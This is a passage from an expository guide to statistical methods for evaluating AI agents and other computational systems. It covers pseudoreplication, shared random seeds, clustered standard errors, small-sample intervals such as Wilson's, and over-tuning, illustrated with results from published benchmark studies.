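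r_A/r_B = σ_A/σ_B

The rule applies when runs of both systems take the same amount of compute. If a run of A took four times as much compute as a run of B, the best ratio would be half as large.

With more than two systems, the tester repeatedly finds the pair whose difference has the largest standard error and adds one run to whichever of the two has less than its share. For percentage differences from a reference system, the shares depend on each system's standard deviation divided by its mean. When only the average difference matters and new instances are easy to obtain, running each system once per instance is still more efficient.

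### How pseudoreplication produces false findings

Treating repeated runs on the same instance as independent evidence can make two equally good systems look different. Suppose agent A fixes one kind of bug with probability 0.8 and another kind with probability 0.4, and agent B has these probabilities reversed. Both kinds are equally common, so both agents have a true average success rate of 0.6. A tester picks ten random bugs, runs each agent 20 times on each bug, and compares the two success rates as if they came from 200 independent runs per agent.

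This calculation gives a standard error of 0.049. The true standard error is 0.134, because ten random bugs often include six or seven of one kind. At the 5% level, the tester would wrongly find a significant difference nearly half the time. More runs per bug increase the rate of false findings, to about 75% with 100 runs of each agent. A paired t-test on the ten differences, one per bug, keeps the rate close to 5%.

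One agent may really be better on the ten bugs tested, so the finding is false only as a claim about bugs in general. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* makes the same point about experiments that give each mouse two treatments several times. Ignoring the grouping of measurements by mouse can produce false positives if the researcher wants conclusions that extend beyond the individual mouse.

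Neuroscientists have studied this design closely because they often measure treated and untreated cells from the same animal. The animals correspond to bugs and the treatments to agents. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* (Aarts, Dolan and colleagues, 2015) reports simulations in which ignoring differences between animals in the size of the effect raised the false positive rate from 5% to between about 20% and 50%. When the animals differed in their average level but not in the size of the effect, ignoring the grouping made the analysis miss real effects more often. A tester who uses an unpaired test on paired data makes this second mistake.

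Pseudoreplication also arises when the systems share no instances. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) considers two groups of ten observations with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, and shows that treating the observations as independent gives false positives 37% of the time. A researcher who trains one agent with each of two methods and tests each agent ten times would run the same risk if scores from the same agent had that correlation. Lazic checked one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and found the error in 12% of the papers. Another 36% may have contained it but gave too little information to tell.

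*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering and computing researchers, gives the example of a network simulation that records a million data packets in one run with one seed. That run is a single observation for a claim about the network design, however many packets it records.

### Giving both systems the same seeds

Run noise can also partly cancel if the two systems' random choices are related. Suppose the tester gives both systems the same random numbers on each instance, and let C be the average covariance between their scores on the same instance. The within-instance part of the variance is then (σ_WA² + σ_WB² − 2C)/(nr). Sharing seeds doesn't change the expected difference between the systems, but it lowers the variance of the estimate if C is positive and raises it if C is negative.

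If model A answers a question correctly with probability 0.6 and model B with probability 0.7, the difference between their scores on independent runs has variance 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45. Suppose instead that one random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, determines both results, and each model is correct when the number is below its success probability. The models then disagree only when the number is between 0.6 and 0.7, so the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

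Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, apply this idea to language models by using the same random numbers to choose each model's tokens. When they compared two small Llama models on computer science questions, they needed 40% fewer samples to reach the same accuracy. The saving was as much as 75% for closely related models and essentially zero for very different ones. The method works directly only for models that divide text into the same set of tokens.

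It is also unsafe when the tester counts how often one model's answer beats the other's. In the example above, with independent runs, B alone is right 28% of the time and A alone 18%. With a shared random number, these figures fall to 10% and zero. The gap is 10 points in both cases, but Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that such changes in win rates can alter the ranking of three or more models.

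Sharing seeds can make comparisons between simulated systems much more precise. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained a simulated government to set taxes for 100 households, with and without the option of paying everyone a basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlation between the two versions' results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the government's goal and the measure. In one setting, the 95% interval for the effect on wealth inequality ran from −0.052 to −0.027, compared with −0.097 to 0.018 when the analysis ignored the pairing. If both versions vary equally and the correlation is 0.9, a paired comparison is as precise as an unpaired one with ten times as many runs.

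Such high correlations are only possible if the seed controls the same events in both systems. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) explains how this can fail in a simulated epidemic. The same seed gives the same sequence of random numbers, but if a new policy leads to one different infection, the simulation uses extra numbers for that person's illness. Every later event then gets a different number than it had under the old policy. The paper's remedy is to tie each random number to a particular event instead of to its place in the sequence.

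Runs of coding agents diverge early, even without random sampling. For one agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, two runs on the same task at temperature zero typically diverged at the 56th token. Two different agents with the same seed are unlikely to stay aligned for longer. Sharing a training seed also does little to align two systems when tiny changes to a network alter its final predictions nearly as much as a new seed does, as Jordan found for image classifiers.

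When C is close to zero, sharing seeds does little harm, though analysing the results as pairs gives a somewhat wider confidence interval if there are few pairs. With five seeds per system, a paired t-interval is about 20% wider than an unpaired one with the same standard error. As with a single system, each instance needs a new seed, which the tester uses for both systems.

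## Instance sets that are related, few or unrepresentative

The formulas so far treat instances as independent random draws from the population. The usual interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, also requires a reasonably large number of instances. Many test sets don't meet these conditions, and running every instance once with a fresh seed doesn't fix this.

### Instances that share a source

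Benchmarks often contain groups of related instances, such as several questions about one passage or several bugs from one software project. The design effect applies to these groups as it does to repeated runs. With V instances from each of S sources and one run per instance, the design effect is 1 + (V − 1)ρ, where ρ is now the correlation between scores on two different instances from the same source. As V grows, the variance of the estimated average approaches ρ(σ_B² + σ_W²)/S, a limit that only more sources can lower.

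A tester who already has the scores can estimate the standard error without knowing ρ. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences:

SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (Y_i − Ȳ)(Y_j − Ȳ)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. If scores within a group tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

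Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, kept the number of problems fixed and changed only the number of sources. The main experiment used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each school mathematics question into a template and fills it with different details to make many variants. A small mathematics model answered every problem 64 times, and each simulated evaluation used 16 of those answers per problem, so run noise was low. The target was the model's average over the whole pool of 250 templates. With 100 problems per evaluation, the results were:

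| Templates × problems | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row because its formula doesn't account for which problems share a template. With ten templates, a ten-point gap between two models tested on separate samples could easily be noise.

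Variants of one template were nearly interchangeable (ρ was about 0.74), so adding more of them barely improves the estimate. With 20 templates, going from five problems per template to ten doubles the number of runs but lowers the standard deviation of the estimate by only about 2%.

The simple design effect for ten templates is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, which would multiply the standard deviation by 2.8. The measured ratio was 3.52, close to the 3.49 predicted when the finite population correction is included. The correction matters because an evaluation with 100 templates uses a large part of the pool, so its score is unusually close to the pool's average. This is also why its interval had 99% coverage instead of 95%. For a claim about a much larger class of templates, 2.8 is the right factor.

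### Software repositories and pilot data

All 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 repositories. Qiu analysed the published results of 129 agents and found a much weaker source effect there, with a median ρ of 0.034. For samples of 40 tasks, the standard deviation of the average score was 7.1 points when the tasks were random and 9.0 when they came from two repositories. Forty tasks from two repositories therefore gave about as precise an estimate as 26 random ones. After an adjustment for difficulty, ρ fell to 0.012, so much of this small effect came from some repositories having harder tasks.

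A small correlation still matters when the groups are large. If the company takes its 100 bugs from five projects, a ρ of 0.034 gives a design effect of 1.65 and raises the standard error from 0.049 to 0.063. For the whole of SWE-bench Verified, with about 42 tasks per repository, the design effect is at least 2.4, and higher if the repositories contribute unequal numbers of tasks. One pass gives DeepSWE-preview a standard error of 2.1 points, which is adequate for a claim about bugs in these 12 repositories. For a claim about bugs in software projects generally, the standard error is at least 3.2 points.

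In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) introduce DigiWorld, a benchmark of 15 simulated mobile apps. They calculate intervals by resampling the tasks within each app but not the apps themselves, because they selected the apps deliberately. The intervals therefore describe average performance on those 15 apps.

Pilot data can help predict how much precision a concentrated sample will lose. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu used ten randomly chosen agents to predict the increase in standard deviation for the other 119. The median prediction was within 3% of the median result as long as the sample included at least two repositories, and predictions from three agents were nearly as accurate as those from ten. Predictions for individual agents were less reliable because ρ varied between them. On GSM-Symbolic, a pilot with 15 original questions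 gave errors between −13% and +16%. That pilot took 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for one full evaluation, so it is worthwhile only for someone who will reuse the estimate.

Pilot data can also help correct the confidence interval after the evaluation. Multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by √(1 + (V − 1)ρ), with ρ from the pilot, raised coverage on the concentrated samples to between 0.93 and 0.98 on GSM-Symbolic and to about 0.95 on SWE-bench Verified. Resampling whole repositories from the evaluation itself gave coverage of only 0.53 for samples from two repositories and zero for samples from one, which contain no information about how repositories differ.

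The correction wasn't good enough for pass@16 (at least one success in 16 attempts). With ten templates, the widened interval had only 76% coverage. The pilot estimates of ρ for this measure varied too widely to be of much use, from 0 to 0.61. Qiu suggests that the simple formula may also omit terms that matter more for pass@16, and advises labelling such intervals as uncalibrated.

A good fit doesn't prove that shared sources cause the extra variation. MATH-500 has no source labels, so Qiu grouped its problems by subject and difficulty and simulated evaluations that took every problem from 12 of the 35 groups. The formula predicted that the standard deviation would rise by a factor of 3.14, and the measured factor was 2.87. Widening the interval raised coverage from 58% to 95%. But the extra variation arose because each evaluation had a different mix of subjects and difficulty levels. When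 every evaluation had the same mix, the ordinary interval had 99% coverage.

More runs don't help in either situation. If the mix of subjects or difficulty levels varies by chance, the tester should set the proportions before drawing the sample. If instances share templates, passages or projects, the tester needs new sources, ideally with one instance from each.

### Too few instances for the usual interval

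Suppose the company tests an agent on 20 independent bugs and it fixes all of them. The sample variance is zero, so the usual interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if the agent could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found intervals like this in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve.) Other intervals extended above 100%.

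The usual interval fails because its centre and width are both estimated from the same few scores. For pass/fail scores, the estimated standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed success rate. If an agent with a high success rate gets a lucky sample, p̂ is too high and the standard error is too small, so the interval is centred too high and is too narrow.

The Wilson interval avoids this by using the standard error that would apply at each possible true rate. It contains every rate p for which the observed rate is within 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n) of p. Solving this condition for p gives, with z = 1.96,

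(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 18 successes in 20, p̂ is 0.9 and z²/n is 0.192. The centre is (0.9 + 0.096)/1.192 = 0.836. The half-width is 1.96 × √(0.0045 + 0.0024)/1.192 = 0.137. The interval runs from 0.70 to 0.97, whereas the usual formula gives 0.77 to 1.03.

Bowyer and colleagues also tested the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. For 20 bugs, the four methods give:

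| Method | 18 of 20 fixed | 20 of 20 fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Usual interval | 0.77 to 1.03 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
| Wilson | 0.70 to 0.97 | 0.84 to 1.00 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.68 to 0.99 | 0.83 to 1.00 |
| Bayesian | 0.70 to 0.97 | 0.84 to 1.00 |

In simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should. Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. The usual interval and the bootstrap interval contained the true rate too rarely. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time.

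That average shortfall is modest, but it is much larger at high success rates, especially on small tests. If an agent's true rate is 0.9, it will fix all of 20 bugs about 12% of the time, and the usual interval contains the true rate only 88% of the time, against 96% for the Wilson interval. With 100 bugs and a true rate of 0.95, the figures are 88% and 97%. With 100 bugs and a true rate of 0.6, the usual interval's coverage is close to 95%.

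This qualifies Miller's advice to use the usual interval but doesn't contradict it for large benchmarks. For example, an agent that solves 31.4% of 500 tasks has a usual interval of 27.3% to 35.5% and a Wilson interval of 27.5% to 35.6%. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately set no exact threshold for when a benchmark is large enough, and there is little reason to look for one, since the Wilson interval is as easy to calculate.

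Two papers from 2026 support the Wilson interval for small samples. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the interval's coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95%, with a low of 89% for a sample of 11 and a true rate of 0.95. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the Wilson interval for pass/fail scores with fewer than 100 instances and advises strongly against bootstrap intervals at that size. If all 20 instances in a sample pass, for example, every resample also contains 20 passes, so the bootstrap interval has zero width.

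Paired comparisons have the same problem. If two agents get the same result on each of 20 bugs, the usual interval for their difference has zero width. Bonett and Price's method adds one imaginary disagreement in each direction before computing the interval, which here runs from −0.13 to 0.13. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for paired scores, but in Arawjo's simulations the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives, and was much faster to compute.

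These methods are easy to use for the population mean when each instance is run once, because the number of successes on n independent random instances then follows a binomial distribution, however much the instances differ in difficulty. With ten runs on each of 20 bugs, the number of successes isn't binomial, and entering the results into the Wilson formula as 200 independent runs would be pseudoreplication. The formula also doesn't work for related instances. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with grouped questions, even intervals based on Miller's clustered standard errors had poor coverage, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups did well.

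A better formula makes the interval reflect the uncertainty more accurately, but narrowing it takes more instances. If an agent has fixed every bug so far, the company needs 73 different bugs without a failure before the Wilson interval excludes success rates below 95%. Repeat runs on the same bugs don't count towards the 73.

### A few hard instances can dominate the mean

Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so no single instance can have a large effect on the average, but running times have no such limit. In experiments by Hutter and colleagues, the hardest instances in one set took a solver about ten times as long as the easiest. In another set, of hardware verification problems, the ratio was at least 100,000. They warn that the hardest instances often dominate the mean in such cases.

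A solver might take one second on 99% of instances and 10,000 seconds on the remaining 1%. Its mean running time is then 101 seconds, and 99% of that comes from the hard instances. A random sample of 100 instances has a 37% chance of containing no hard ones, in which case the sample average is one second and its estimated standard error is zero. With one hard instance in the sample, the average is 101 seconds, and with two it is 201.

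Extra runs on an unlucky sample would only reproduce the one-second average. More instances help, but slowly. With 2,000 instances, the standard error is still 22 seconds, or 22% of the mean. If the tester can recognise likely hard instances beforehand, perhaps by their size, it is far more efficient to draw half of the sample from the hard group and then weight each group's average by its true share of the population.

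Many testers stop long runs at a time limit, which reduces the variance but changes the mean being estimated. With a limit of 100 seconds, the solver's mean is 2 seconds if each stopped run counts as 100 seconds, and 11 seconds if it counts as 1,000 seconds, ten times the limit. Hutter and colleagues used the factor of ten and got qualitatively similar results with factors of one and 100, but they were ranking solver settings, not estimating a true mean.

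The median, here one second, is another stable alternative. It is the right summary for someone who wants to know how long a typical instance takes. But Hutter and colleagues point out that a solver tuned for median running time might never finish just under half of its runs. Anyone who has to pay for all the computing time needs the mean, including its unstable part.

### Test cases chosen for convenience

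The way researchers choose a sample can also bias it. They usually test methods for controlling traffic lights on a few selected intersections, although a city has many, with different layouts and amounts of traffic. *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues, 2022) compared six such methods on 164 intersections based on data from Salt Lake City, with a separately trained agent for each intersection. It weighted the results by how common each kind of intersection was.

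The score was the average delay per vehicle relative to a simple, untuned timer, so a score below 1 beat the timer. On a single intersection in the German city of Ingolstadt, the learning method IPPO scored 0.84. Over the 164 intersections it scored 1.7, the worst of the six. A tuned timer and another conventional controller beat all four learning methods over the 164 intersections, although the tuned timer had done poorly on the single one.

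Using more training seeds in Ingolstadt would have given a more precise estimate of the 0.84 but would not have corrected the ranking. The two results also come from different cities, so the gap may partly reflect differences between them. Jayawardana and colleagues say their results are evidence against testing on a single intersection, not against using reinforcement learning for traffic lights.

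They found similar reversals on standard control tasks. In cartpole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, four learning methods all achieved a perfect score on the usual version, but their scores differed clearly over 576 versions of the task. Results on half-cheetah and a pendulum task also changed when the researchers varied those tasks. In a smaller experiment, the simplified version of a task was generally easier than the others, so choosing it for convenience tends to make every method look better.

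Training a separate agent for every version takes a lot of computation, so Jayawardana and colleagues tried testing only some of the intersections. In one approach, they grouped similar intersections with a clustering algorithm, tested the central one in each group, and weighted its result by the group's share of the intersections. These estimates were generally closer to the full result than those from random samples, and they varied less. They were reasonably accurate when half of the intersections were tested.

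A drawback of clustering is that the central intersection may be easier than the rest of its group, and the tester can't tell with only one test per group. Drawing one or two intersections at random from each group instead would keep most of the benefit and make the estimate unbiased. With two per group, the tester could also calculate a standard error.

Random selection can also be biased if it picks groups of instances with equal probability, whatever their size. When Qiu first picked repositories with equal probability and then picked tasks within them, the average was 3 to 4 points below the true score on the 500 tasks, because small repositories were over-represented. Choosing more tasks this way wouldn't remove the bias. Weighting the results by task difficulty removed most of it.

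### Tuning and testing on the same instances

Even a sample that was representative at the start becomes less so when developers use it to make choices. Suppose the company tries 100 versions of its agent's instructions, each once on the same 100 bugs, and keeps the version with the highest score. Suppose also that the wording makes no difference, so every version has a success rate of 0.9 on the 50 easy bugs and 0.3 on the 50 hard ones. The true average is 0.60, but the best of the 100 scores will be about 0.70 because of luck in the runs alone. If the company ran the winner again on the same bugs with fresh seeds, it would score about 0.60.

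Fresh seeds don't help if a version scored well because the chosen instances happened to suit it. Suppose instead that each version always fixes the same bugs, a random 60% that differs between versions. The best score on 100 bugs would then be about 0.72, and the company would get the same score every time it repeated the test. Only a test on new bugs would show that the winner is no better than the others.

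Researchers who tune solvers call both effects over-tuning. Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017), in *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration*, isolated the effect of seeds by tuning a randomized solver, Saps, on a single instance. They used an automatic tuning program, SMAC, to look for settings that needed the fewest search steps. Different versions of the experiment evaluated each setting on one, ten or 100 fixed seeds, or on a number of seeds that SMAC increased for the most promising settings. They repeated the tuning ten times for each version and tested the chosen settings on 1,000 new seeds.

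With one fixed seed, SMAC quickly found settings that looked better than those from any other version, but they did badly on new seeds. Settings tuned on ten or 100 seeds took longer to find but did better on the new seeds. The adaptive method was fast and gave the best results on new seeds. New seeds are trivial to generate, so there is no reason to tune on a fixed one. Eggensperger and colleagues also advise against treating the seed as a setting to optimise.

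Over-tuning to instances is harder to avoid because new instances are scarcer. Eggensperger and colleagues compared how settings ranked on training and test instances. For the solver Clasp on one family of chessboard puzzles, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.99. For the solver Lingeling on a mixed set of industrial problems, the correlation for the tuned settings was only 0.15. Lingeling's training set contained only problems that existing solvers could finish in time, and its test set contained the ones they couldn't, so adding more training problems chosen in the same way would not have fixed the mismatch.

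Eggensperger and colleagues suggest that 50 instances may be enough for tuning if they are much alike. For varied sets, they recommend at least 300 and preferably over 1,000. Earlier experiments by Hutter and colleagues show why. They repeatedly chose the best of up to 1,000 settings on ten training instances. In three of the six experiments, the chosen settings did clearly worse on new instances than in training. In two of those three, considering more settings eventually made the results on new instances worse. On the most varied set, even settings chosen on 70 training instances were on average slightly worse than the solver's defaults, although the candidates included better ones.

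Such failures may be unusual. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed a large amount of data on tuning machine-learning models. They found over-tuning more common than researchers had assumed, but usually mild and only occasionally severe. A developer can't tell from the training scores whether over-tuning is mild or severe.

The remedy, which Birattari and colleagues borrow from machine learning, is to tune and test on separate instances. The test instances give an unbiased estimate only if the developer doesn't also use them to choose between settings. Eggensperger and colleagues therefore recommend using the training instances to choose the best of several tuning results, and running only that one on the test instances.

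Agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing are an extreme case. D'Oro and colleagues recorded a leading model's actions when it succeeded at a task, then wrote a small script that repeated them without looking at the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks that always start from the same state, the script scored 71.1% and the model 70.6%. On MobileWorld, the script scored 41.5% and the model 32.7%. D'Oro and colleagues also prove that if the tasks run identically each time, a script that draws on k recorded attempts per task has an expected score equal to the model's pass@k.

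Rerunning the script with new seeds would give nearly the same high scores, and so would adding tasks that already had a recorded solution. But on DigiWorld, where each test starts with a different combination of data, visual theme and opening screen, the script's score fell to 6.9%, while the model scored 45.7%.
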